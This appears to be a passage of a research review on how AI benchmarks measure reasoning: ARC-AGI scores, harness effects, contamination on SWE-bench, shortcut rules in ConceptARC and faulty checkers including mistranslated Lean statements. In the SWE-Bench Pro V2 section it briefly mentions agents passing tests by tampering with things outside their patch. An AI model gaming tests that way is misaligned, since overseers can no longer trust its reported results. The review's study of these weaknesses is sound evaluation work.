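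In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. It solved 44% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 7% of those in ARC-AGI-2. Its training data included the examples from the evaluation puzzles, but not the test answers, so it learned from all the puzzles together and could apply what it learned from one to another. By the end of 2026, a network with 76 million weights, also trained from scratch, had reached 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard, above the previous year's winning score.

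These scores look poor next to 91.25%, but they would look better under Chollet's formula. A tiny network starts with almost no relevant knowledge and sees relatively few puzzles. It may go through them 100,000 times, but the formula counts only new, relevant information as experience. The designers do supply some knowledge by adding altered copies of the puzzles, from which the network can learn which changes leave a rule intact. Even so, a network that scores 8% this way may learn more efficiently, per bit of information, than a language model that scores several times as high, though this is a guess because there is no way to compute P.

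AlexNot, the program in Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, uses no neural networks. It runs an evolutionary search for short programs that reproduce a puzzle's examples as closely as possible, with hand-written pattern-matchers based on Core Knowledge to guide the search. AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public evaluation set, using 30 seconds of CPU time per puzzle. That is close to the 12.6% that won third place in the 2025 contest, though the contest puzzles were private and anyone could study the public ones.

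They also combined AlexNot with NVARC and scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, which they present as evidence that symbolic and neural methods work better together. The idea is plausible, since the two methods should make different mistakes, but the gain is small. NVARC's released model had reached 29.72% alone, and Nguyen and Trinh found that scores from repeated runs of identical NVARC set-ups had a standard deviation of 1.94 points, so a single combined run could have scored higher by luck.

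AlexNot is more useful as evidence about the test. A search with the right built-in ideas solved about one ARC-AGI-2 puzzle in eight using little compute, and brute force had similarly solved many of the first version's puzzles in 2020. Hand-written search, tiny networks trained from scratch and large language models have all scored points. These systems differ enormously in what they know beforehand and how much they learn from the examples, so the score alone does not show which kind of system earned it.

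### Efficiency in dollars

ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots each system's score against its cost per task, which is a different measure of efficiency from Chollet's. The table gives some of the figures for ARC-AGI-2.

| System | Score | Puzzles | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNot | 13.33% | Public | $0.000035 |
| NVARC | 24.03% | Private | $0.20 |
| Qwen3.8-27B with long reasoning | 42.4% | Semi-private | $0.45 |
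| Poetiq's loop with GPT-5.2 | 75% | Public | Under $8 |

Cost is easy to measure, and counting it discourages people from winning by sheer computing power. But the measure covers only the cost of running the system. It leaves out the cost of training GPT-5.2 and of producing NVARC's millions of training samples, which is where the priors came from. A system that had memorised every rule it needed could be extremely cheap to run, even though it would have learned almost nothing by Chollet's definition.

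The 2019 paper describes a better test that the static contests never adopted. The solver would ask for new inputs, propose outputs and get feedback until it could reliably answer any further case, instead of receiving a fixed set of examples. Its score would be the amount of feedback it needed. This would still not control for priors, but it would measure how many examples a system uses, which the fraction of puzzles solved does not. ARC-AGI-3, the interactive version released in March 2026, moves in this direction by making the solver explore an unfamiliar game.

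Chollet's formal model also treats each task separately and resets the system in between, so it gives no credit for ideas developed on one puzzle and reused on another. The paper notes that the model could be extended to lifelong learning. *Continual-ARC* (2026) tries to measure something similar by presenting puzzles as a stream and holding back some of the rules for a separate test. AI agents wrote candidate rules for its private set, and the researchers checked how often models could solve them at first sight. Without that baseline, a good score late in the stream might show only that the rules were easy.

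### Tasks that require invention

The 2026 contest was the last to use ARC-AGI-2. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* had already described both static versions as effectively saturated, largely because of the software that developers had built around the models. The foundation is developing ARC-AGI-4 and hopes to launch it in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, it will focus on what the organisers call the "invention gap", with tasks that require a solver to create new ideas, not just apply known ones.

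A test of invention would address the main weakness of the earlier puzzles, whose rules combine familiar ideas such as symmetry, counting and contact. A system with a broad enough stock of such ideas can solve those puzzles by finding the right combination. The new test would need problems that no existing stock of ideas is enough to solve, and its designers would have to decide what counts as new. An idea that is new to the puzzle's author may still be in a model's training data. Marking will also be harder, because an output grid is either right or wrong, while a solver that invents something may produce a good answer that nobody had thought of.

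## How much does the test set-up decide the result?

A model's score depends partly on its harness, the software around it during a test. The harness controls what the model can remember, which tools it can use, what feedback it gets and how many attempts it has. In 2026, changing the harness took one model from near-total failure to near-total success on a test of obscure programming languages. Another model's score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% on a set of games with no stated rules.

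### Programming in an unfamiliar language

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tests language models on 80 short programming problems in five rarely used languages. Brainfuck has only eight commands, which move along a row of numbers and change them one step at a time. Befunge-98 programs run on a two-dimensional grid of characters. Whitespace uses only spaces, tabs and line breaks, a Shakespeare program looks like the script of a play, and Unlambda builds everything from functions. All five can express any algorithm that Python can, so a model that knows the algorithm only has to work out how to write it. GitHub, the main website for sharing code, had about 685,000 projects tagged as Python, 2,028 as Brainfuck and 11 as Shakespeare.

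The prompt contained documentation for the language and a description of the problem, and a program had to pass six tests. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python. In the other languages, no model solved more than 11.2%, and all the solved problems were among the 20 easiest.

Few-shot prompting hardly helped. Sharma and Chopra report that three worked examples raised accuracy by an average of 0.8 percentage points, but their results for individual models and languages suggest a gain of only about 0.25 points, from 26 correct programs out of 2,000 to 31. The highest score, 11.2%, came from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in Befunge-98 when it could run its program, see what went wrong and revise it up to five times. Sharma and Chopra concluded that the models lacked basic familiarity with the languages and that revision could not make up for this.

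Three months later, the same researchers and a colleague got very different results. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, tested GPT-5.4 and five other models as coding agents. Each agent worked through the 80 problems in order. It could edit files and run code without limit, and it kept its files for later problems. It had three submissions per problem, and the feedback gave only the number of hidden tests passed. The feedback in the first study had been more helpful because it included the correct outputs.

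The table shows the percentage of problems solved. The researchers left out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow.

| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.8% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 87.5% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 70.0% | 80.0% | 15.0% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8% | 21.3% | 13.8% | 6.3% | 32.5% |
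| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 24.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3% | 2.5% | 6.3% | 5.0% | 11.3% |

GPT-5.4 ran at its highest reasoning setting in both studies. Its score rose from 0% to 100% on Whitespace, and from a previous best of 6.2% to 98.8% on Brainfuck. The first study's scores were correct for its test conditions, but they were far below what the model could achieve with a programmer's ordinary tools.

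Even with the tools, however, some models did poorly. On SWE-Bench Verified, which tests agents on real problems in Python projects, all six models scored between 73.0% and 79.6%. Their scores were much further apart in the unfamiliar languages, even though they had the same opportunities to run code and save files. The brand of harness made little difference, as the two best agents each solved one or two fewer problems out of 80 in a different one.

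### Programs that write programs

The logs show how the strongest agents did so well. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, they often wrote a Python program to generate the code instead of writing it directly. On one early problem, Opus 4.6 wrote a 1,884-character Brainfuck program by hand, which failed. It then wrote a Python generator, whose 24,500-character output passed all six tests.

In raw Brainfuck, a programmer must remember which cell holds which number and write out every step of printing a result. An agent using Python can name the cell, put the printing steps in a function, and reuse both on the next problem. Researchers who study library learning call these reusable pieces abstractions, and the agents built them during the test.

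When generators were forbidden, Opus 4.6 solved 27 Brainfuck problems instead of 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29 instead of 79. To enforce the ban, Sharma and colleagues also took away the agents' access to the command line, which may account for some of the drop. GPT-5.4 still solved far more problems than the five it had managed at best in the first study, so generators explain only part of its improvement. In most cases, generators written in JavaScript or Rust worked nearly as well as Python ones, so the benefit did not depend on Python.

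This is better evidence that machines benefit from their own abstractions than Ma and colleagues found in ordinary Python projects, where agents that reused more of their own functions solved no more tasks. The results probably differ because an agent can easily rewrite a Python function, while rewriting a long stretch of Brainfuck gives it many chances to make a mistake.

Sharma and colleagues then tried to pass the strategy on to three weaker models. One version of the test gave the models written advice, such as to use a generator and build reusable parts. Another gave them both the advice and a small library of helper code, drawn mostly from Opus 4.6's sessions. The library could allocate memory cells, do arithmetic and print numbers, but contained no solutions. The table gives the number of problems solved out of 80.

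| Agent and language | No help | Written advice | Advice and helper code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| Sonnet 4.6, Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Haiku 4.5, Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Haiku 4.5, Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Advice made little difference, but with the helper code, Sonnet 4.6 matched Opus 4.6 in Brainfuck and beat it in Befunge-98. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini could evidently use good abstractions but had trouble creating them, while Haiku could do neither. The gains may be smaller on other problems, because the helper code came from sessions on these same 80 problems.

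This experiment also shows why a score is hard to interpret unless you know what was in the harness. Sonnet's score in Brainfuck rose from 15% to 80% with no change to its weights, because another model had already done the part that was hardest for Sonnet.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is the interactive successor to Chollet's grid puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small games, of which 25 are public. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can take a few actions, such as pressing one of five keys or selecting a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The first level is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

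The score measures how few actions a player needs. For each completed level, it is

(h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the AI system took and h is a human baseline, roughly the median among the people who finished the level. A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets (1/2)², or 25%. One that takes ten times as many would get 1%, although in practice the foundation stops a system at five times the human number. Using fewer actions than the baseline earns a small bonus, but the bonus cannot make up for an unfinished level.

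Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Suppose a system matches the human baseline on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions as the baseline on the fourth and never finishes the fifth. The fourth level then counts for a quarter of its weight and the fifth for nothing, so the system's score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 15, or about 47%.

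A system therefore loses points by exploring a game, but only its actions in the game count. Between actions, it can think, write code or simulate thousands of moves without losing any.

As with ARC-AGI-2, the claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means only that some people can solve each game. Ten people tried each one, and at least two had to finish every level. OpenAI later estimated from the game logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

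When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best model on the official leaderboard, Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. GPT-5.4, which did well in the unfamiliar programming languages, scored 0.20%. The next models did not beat Opus 4.6. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, a study of 160 replays, gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

### What the model could remember

OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examines the model's games and attributes much of the trouble to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after each action. The model could see its past moves and short notes on them, but not its reasoning, so it had to work out the game again on every turn. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the record once it exceeded 175,000 characters.

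OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning from one action to the next and summarised old material instead of losing it (compaction). On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI retains reasoning both when it trains its models and when it runs them in its products, so the official harness had tested the model under unfamiliar conditions.

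GPT-6 Astra followed in September. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reports the model's scores on the semi-private games, which are harder than the public ones. The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, while the "provider adapter" preserves the model's reasoning and uses compaction. The table shows the score and approximate total cost for four levels of reasoning effort.

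| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |

Astra did much better with the standard harness when it thought for longer, but with the adapter, the amount of thinking hardly mattered. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning switched off. That should have left little private thinking to preserve, so some of the adapter's benefit probably came from better access to the history of the game. Long reasoning may partly compensate for poor memory by letting the model reconstruct what it has forgotten.

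Constantin is right to object to a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the scores came from different harnesses. But the article's title goes too far, since Astra, the newer model, was much better at the games in either harness. With the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. With reasoning retained and compaction switched on, Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public games and Astra scored 99.9% on the harder ones.

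As it played, Astra also wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules, then used a shorthand it had invented to track the game's state and plan its moves. ARC Prize describes the resulting notes as compact symbolic models of the game world. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

The notation fits the argument for program synthesis fairly well, since Astra wrote a program, or something close to one, without being asked. But ARC Prize only observed this behaviour. An experiment like the ban on Brainfuck generators would show whether the notation helped Astra win or only recorded what it had already worked out.

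By December, the harness could determine which company appeared to be ahead. With the provider adapter, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, as TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) also reports. With the standard harness, it scored 70.3%, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 81.2%, according to Faisal. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% with an adapter and 49.8% without one.

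The offline contest on Kaggle had a different set of games and much tighter limits on computing. The research group Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, and the $700,000 grand prize remained unclaimed. Frieder reached 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard with a system that ran for nine hours on one graphics processor. Its agents tested their ideas with short sequences of actions and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. The system did not train weights on the test games, so it kept everything it learned about a game in its context or files.

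### Does the harness do the learning?

A person would also struggle with these games if, on every turn, they forgot why they had made the previous move. Learning from experience requires remembering it, and a language model with fixed weights can do that only through its context or files. On this view, the standard harness mostly measured how well a model copes with forgetting, a problem none of the human testers had. People also use notebooks, calculators and computers for demanding work, and nobody considers them unintelligent for needing these tools.

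The harness may, however, supply the skills that the test was meant to measure. ARC-AGI-3 is supposed to test whether a system can explore, model its surroundings, set goals and plan. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* describes a harness called Schema that has a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything seen so far, and plan inside it. The model still has to discover the rules, but people have told it how. The human testers worked out their own approach and had no external tools.

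The set-up behind the 99% score also allowed second attempts. If Opus 4.8 scored below 80 on a game, Zeng and colleagues ran the game again with the stronger Fable 5 and kept the higher score. That makes sense for a product, but the test was designed to measure performance on a first encounter with a game. The games were also public, so the harness designers could have studied them. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source toolkit for building agents, reports a similar jump for Opus 5, from 30.16% on the official leaderboard to 99.95% with its own harness.

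ARC Prize had argued against harnesses in March. It had hired researchers to build them around three public games, then tested the harnesses on other games. In a variant of one game, a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. In another game, the model scored 0% with or without it. ARC Prize concluded that such harnesses contain strategies that do not transfer to new games.

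These two games are extreme examples, and an average over all the games would be more informative. The Duke harness let a model use Python to search its record of past moves, a technique that is useful in far more than three games. In December, Alexis Fox, first author of the Duke work, and colleagues won the foundation's main paper prize for a similar approach.

Chollet has since changed which set-ups he accepts. In a reply to OpenAI quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he accepted general-purpose settings that are available to every customer and were not developed for the test. He still ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He added that different settings for different companies could make comparisons unequal, but that this was acceptable if testers clearly reported the settings and the cost.

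This rule is sensible, and it supports counting Astra's 99.9% as a real achievement. Keeping a model's reasoning gives it no hints about any game, and its developers could not study the semi-private games. The rule is harder to apply to Schema. Writing a hypothesis as a program and testing it is good practice in any science, so a developer could build the same method into a general-purpose product. The same software would then count as fair or unfair depending on why it was written. ARC Prize itself expected the best general ideas from outside harnesses to end up inside commercial models, as chain-of-thought reasoning had.

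### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

To compare two models, a tester should give them the same games, tools, feedback, number of attempts and limits on actions and computing. Designers should finalize the harness before they see any test games. The models should also have equal access to their own past reasoning. Identical software does not guarantee this, because a harness that discards private reasoning does more harm to a model trained to rely on that reasoning. The best solution is probably to run each model both in a common harness and with its developer's general-purpose settings, then publish both scores with their costs, as ARC Prize did for Astra.

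A comparison with people needs the same care. If the machine can write and run code, some of the people taking the test should be able to as well, or at least have pencil and paper. If people get one attempt, a system that picks the better of two runs has an advantage.

To measure learning itself, a tester would keep the model and harness fixed and vary only the experience. For example, one copy of a system could play the fifth level of a game after completing the first four, while another started there. The difference between their scores on that level would show how much the system had learned from the earlier ones. A harness that supplied a good general strategy would help both copies, so much of its effect would cancel out. A harness that improved memory would help mainly the first copy and increase the difference, as it should, because the earlier levels help only if the system remembers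 them.

The same method would work for unfamiliar programming languages. One agent could attempt the last 20 problems with all the files it had written for the first 60, and another could attempt them with an empty workspace. If the first agent did much better, the gain would have to come from those files, since both agents would have the same weights, tools and documentation.

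## When does a correct answer fail to show the intended ability?

Even with a fair set-up, a system can pass a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. It may have seen the answer in training, its rule may work only by coincidence, or the checker may accept a wrong answer.

### Answers from memory

Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test problems or close variants of them. It is a particular concern for SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks built from real bugs in public software projects. Given a project's code and a description of a bug, the model must write a patch (a set of changes to the code) that passes the tests. The real fix is public and often older than the model. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the best-known version, SWE-bench Verified, because of contamination. When Anthropic reported results for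 Claude Opus 4.7, it left out problems that showed signs of memorisation.

Researchers can check for memorization by withholding information. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026), experts split each bug description into small pieces and showed them to a model one at a time, starting with the vaguest. The model couldn't see the project's code, the fix or the tests. After each round, the experts checked whether its output contained specific details they hadn't shown it yet.

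This method needs a baseline, because a model may guess a detail correctly. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a study in which models gave the correct file paths up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench and up to 53% of the time for files from outside it. Most of the apparent recall may therefore come from informed guessing or general knowledge of popular software. The paper also cites an earlier finding that for 32.67% of successful patches, the bug description or its comments already contained the solution, so the model did not have to work it out.

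*SWE Atlas* compared agents' work with the reference solutions. The agents' tests typically shared only about 10% of their added lines with the reference tests, so the agents were evidently not copying word for word. But a model can reproduce a memorized fix in different code.

When *BenchChecker* (2026) excluded contaminated cases, the scores of the ten best systems on SWE-bench Verified fell by up to 11.8% in relative terms. On bugs that take a person one to four hours to fix, all ten scores fell by more than 20%. On Multi-SWE-bench, a harder test whose leading systems used older models, the largest fall was 55.9%. The paper infers that models rely more on memory as bugs get harder. That seems plausible, although a model could have solved some of the excluded bugs without remembering them.

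Another remedy is to change the problems. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested two recent models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 89 programming tasks and on versions with slightly different requirements or starting code. Their scores were 13.3 and 15.8 percentage points lower on the changed versions. These drops could indicate contamination, but the changes could also have made the tasks harder. As more direct evidence of contamination, the paper reports that some base models (models trained only to predict text) reproduced complete benchmark questions and reference answers that were not in their input.

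*AlgoBench* (2026) sorts programming problems by the year they were published, which offers a way to separate memory from difficulty. The altered versions are all new. The figures below are for GPT-4o, and I calculated the middle column from the other two.

| Problems published in | Original version | Altered version | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 82.4% | 44.2% | 38.2 |
| 2024 | 63.8% | 40.7% | 23.1 |

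GPT-4o did much better on old problems than on recent ones when the problems were in their original form. Its scores on the altered versions differed by less than four points, so the older problems were probably not much easier. Memory is a good explanation for the extra 15 points in the gap between original and altered scores on the 2020 problems. *AlgoBench* treats that whole gap as a measure of how much memory can contribute, which is probably an overestimate. GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and could have seen few of that year's problems, so most of the remaining 23 points may be there because the altered versions were harder.

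Mathematics tests use similar remedies. GSM-Symbolic, which *PotARCin* cites as a model for its own approach, generates variants of word problems from templates, and small changes to the problems made models less reliable. ProofBench instead keeps its theorems private.

Keeping test problems private is less effective when they closely resemble public ones. While verifying Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC, the ARC Prize Foundation found the phrase "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid" in the model's reasoning. The prompt contained only grids of numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor colours, yet the model used ARC's own colour code. *ARC Prize 2025* presents this as strong evidence that the model was trained on a good deal of ARC data. The foundation believes that such familiarity also helps on the private puzzles, but could not say by how much.

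### The right answer from the wrong rule

ConceptARC is a set of ARC-style puzzles about 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". Each concept has ten puzzles with three test grids each, for a total of 480. Its designers made the puzzles easy for people. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reports that in the first tests, people got 91% right, the winning program from the first ARC contest got 52%, and GPT-4 got 25%.

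Two years later, OpenAI's o3 scored 77.1%, compared with 73% for people. The human figure is lower than before, probably because it counts only first attempts. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, asked whether o3 and two other models had grasped the concepts. They had each model state its rule as well as produce the grid, then sorted the rules by hand into those that were intended, those that were unintended but still fitted all the examples, and those that did not fit them.

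The table shows the rules behind the correct grids when models received the puzzles as text and could run Python.

| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Wrong rule | Unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

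About 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule. Many of these rules relied on the numbers that stand for colours in the text version of the puzzles. In one puzzle, the solver had to recolour an outlier, and o3's rule picked out the colour with the largest number. This worked because the outlier's colour happened to have the largest number in both examples. In another, the answer was the colour in the middle of a row, but Claude sorted the least common numbers and returned the second smallest.

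A few examples always fit many rules, so an unintended rule isn't illogical, but it may fail on the next case. Extra test grids reveal it only if the intended and unintended rules give different answers on them. In a puzzle about overlapping shapes, Claude took the bottom shape to be the one that filled the smallest share of its surrounding rectangle, and this unintended rule would have worked on all the puzzle's test grids.

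A model's stated rule may also differ from whatever produced its answer. Beger and colleagues found that the stated rule matched the model's answer grid in over 90% of cases, which makes the rules reasonable evidence, though not proof, of how the models solved the puzzles. The rules also varied between runs; when each model attempted 48 test grids three times, its three rules fell into the same category in only about 55% of cases.

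Beger's group replaced the ten digits in the original ARC puzzles with symbols such as "!" and "&" to test whether models depended on the number code. Averaged over two runs, GPT-5.2's score fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. They concluded that the model had overfitted to the usual format. However, grids of digits are common in many kinds of data, so part of the drop may come from the model's familiarity with such grids in general rather than with ARC.

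Accuracy can also understate a model's ability. When o3 received the puzzles as images, it produced the correct grid 29.2% of the time but stated the intended rule 40.0% of the time. It often misread the size of a grid or put an object slightly out of place.

Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) tried to make lucky answers rarer in *ConceptARC at Scale* by using more test grids. They generated 1,600 new puzzles about the same 16 concepts, each with three examples and ten test grids, and reviewed every puzzle by hand. The best of the eight language models they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%.

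That 23% is not as bad as it looks, because one wrong grid fails the whole puzzle. A model that understood a rule perfectly but slipped on one grid in 20 would get all ten right only about 60% of the time. But if Qwen had a 63% chance of getting each grid right regardless of the puzzle, it would complete only about 1% of the puzzles, so it seems to have a reliable grasp of some rules and a partial grasp of many others.

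The eight models averaged 54% on the original ConceptARC and 31% on the new puzzles. Contamination may explain some of the gap, since the originals have been public since 2023, but the new puzzles may also be harder. For example, the new counting puzzles show their answers as stripes drawn over the input grid, whereas the originals usually use separate bars.

Another experiment suggests that three examples are often too few to rule out shortcuts. Mondorf and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on the examples from all 1,600 puzzles. With three examples per puzzle, it solved all ten test grids in 2% of the puzzles. With 24, it did so in 58%, more than any of the language models did with three. The small number of examples makes few-shot tests interesting, but it also makes it easier for a wrong rule to fit them all.

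The researchers also examined the models' internal representations. In Qwen's middle layers, puzzles that required the same operation, such as moving or recolouring an object, had similar representations even when they looked quite different. Two puzzles with the same operation were closer together than two with different operations 73.4% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Controlling for visual similarity lowered this only to 71.6%. The model thus appears to form some general abstractions, but nobody has yet altered these representations to see whether the model uses them to solve the puzzles.

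### Can the system use the rule in other ways?

Someone who has understood a rule should be able to do more than apply it once. *PotARCin* therefore tests five other uses of the rule behind each ARC puzzle:

1. **Definition:** write a program that applies the rule to any suitable grid.
2. **Classification:** decide whether each of five input-output pairs follows the rule.
3. **Generation:** invent a new pair that follows it.
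4. **Editing:** repair a pair that breaks it.
5. **Inversion:** given an output, find an input that would produce it.

The name refers to "Potemkin understanding", which means correct answers that give a false impression of understanding. The table compares accuracy on the ordinary ARC task with the share of puzzles on which a model passed all five tests. The 50 new puzzles were made for the study.

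| Model | Public puzzles, ordinary task | Public puzzles, all five | New puzzles, ordinary task | New puzzles, all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 58.2% | 45% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 37.6% | 64% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 46.6% | 31% | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 20.6% | 24% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 38.6% | 17% | 2% |

The extra tests show differences between models that ordinary accuracy does not. Kimi did worse than MiniMax on the ordinary task but passed all five tests on nearly twice as many public puzzles.

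However, much of the drop is expected when a model must pass all five tests. GPT-5.4 passed each test on 74% to 85% of the public puzzles. It passed all five on 46.6%, compared with the 34% expected if its successes had been independent. To check whether the variety of tests matters, the researchers retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles it had passed. One attempt at each of the five tests exposed a failure 25.5% of the time, while five attempts at a single test did so 20.2% of the time. Testing the rule in different ways does reveal some additional failures, but most seem to come from ordinary unreliability.

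The paper also reports that models contradict rules they have stated correctly. When a model had written a correct program but gave a wrong answer on another test, the program agreed with the answer only 21.1% of the time on the public puzzles. Low agreement is expected here, because a correct program should nearly always disagree with a wrong answer. The frequency of these wrong answers is more informative. By the paper's counts, models with a correct program still misjudged about 7% of the pairs in the classification test and failed 16% of the generation tests. On the new puzzles, they misjudged 19% of the pairs. Each test also began in a fresh context, so the model could not see its program. A person who worked out the same rule from scratch five times might sometimes contradict themselves too.

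### Does the answer change when it should?

*Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (Kim and Kim, 2026) proposes testing whether a system's behaviour follows changes in the task. If only the appearance of a puzzle changes, the system should keep applying the same rule, and if the rule changes, its answers should change to match.

Three ARC puzzles illustrate this. In the first, coloured cells fall to the bottom of the grid. The second adds a grey background, but the cells still fall individually. In the third, connected cells fall together as a single object. A solver that has understood the first puzzle should ignore the grey background in the second but keep the object in the third intact. Both comparisons are necessary because a system that ignores every change would pass the first, and a system that reacts to every change might pass the second.

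The same idea applies to new evidence within a task. Suppose the player of a game believes that a rod's white end can move and its grey end is fixed. Clicking the grey end then swaps their roles. A system that learns from this should give up its belief about the grey end, keep its belief about the white one, and act accordingly. Kim and Kim suggest running several copies of the system from this point, giving one the contradictory evidence and the others confirming evidence, irrelevant evidence or none. If the copies differ only in what they have just seen, the tester can tell a revised belief from another lucky guess.

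This proposal directly addresses the weakness of a single correct answer, but Kim and Kim have not yet tested any models with it. It can also be hard to change one thing at a time. For instance, if colour determines what an object does, swapping the colours changes the rule as well as the appearance.

### When the checker is wrong

Suppose a programmer has to write a function that returns the largest number in a list, and the only tests are [1, 5, 3] and [2, 8]. A program that starts at 0 and keeps any larger number it finds will pass both tests, so a score based on them would count it as correct. But it returns 0 for [−3, −1], where the right answer is −1.

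In 2023, the EvalPlus project examined this problem in HumanEval, then one of the most popular programming benchmarks for language models. Its researchers generated about 80 times as many test cases and found errors in many programs that had passed the original tests.

Tests can also reject good solutions. *Cross-Context Verification* reports that OpenAI audited 138 of o3's failures on SWE-bench Verified and blamed 59.4% of them on flawed tests. This was one reason OpenAI recommended that developers stop reporting scores on the benchmark.

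*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) shows how much work it can take to repair a benchmark thoroughly. AI agents audited 731 programming tasks, and engineers settled the doubtful cases. The team also had some tasks solved again without using the original solution, and made the tests harder to fool. It repaired or retired 480 tasks, almost two thirds of the total. The benchmark now grades each patch in a clean copy of the software, so an agent can't pass by tampering with anything outside the patch. The best systems solve nearly all the repaired tasks, but the original fixes were public before these models were trained. Even with better checking, these results don't show that the models worked out the solutions themselves.

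Formal proofs avoid the problem of weak tests because a proof covers every case. But Lean checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement, so it will also accept a proof of a statement that doesn't match the intended theorem.

The twin prime conjecture, for example, says that there are infinitely many primes p for which p + 2 is also prime. One correct way to put this is that for every number N, there is a prime p such that

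p > N **and** p + 2 is prime.

Someone translating it into Lean might write this instead:

**if** p > N, **then** p + 2 is prime.

The second version is trivial to prove with p = 3. Since 5 is prime, the "then" part is true whatever N is. Lean would accept this proof, and a careless tester would credit the system with proving a famous conjecture.

A bad translation into Lean can also make a true claim false. When Lean subtracts natural numbers, it stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. The rule that (a − b) + b = a then fails whenever b is larger than a. A prover would lose a point for not proving this rule, even though the translated version is false.

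Such mistakes are common enough to matter. Experts found 33 issues in TaoBench's translations. Besides using expert review, a tester can try to prove the negation of each statement, check that the statement's assumptions can all be true at once, and look for suspiciously short proofs. If two people translate a problem independently, a proof that their versions are equivalent is good evidence that neither made a mistake, although both may have misread the problem in the same way.

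### Don't people take shortcuts too?

People also guess, remember answers and use rules of thumb. If they do so as often as machines do, it would be unfair to penalize only machines for taking shortcuts.

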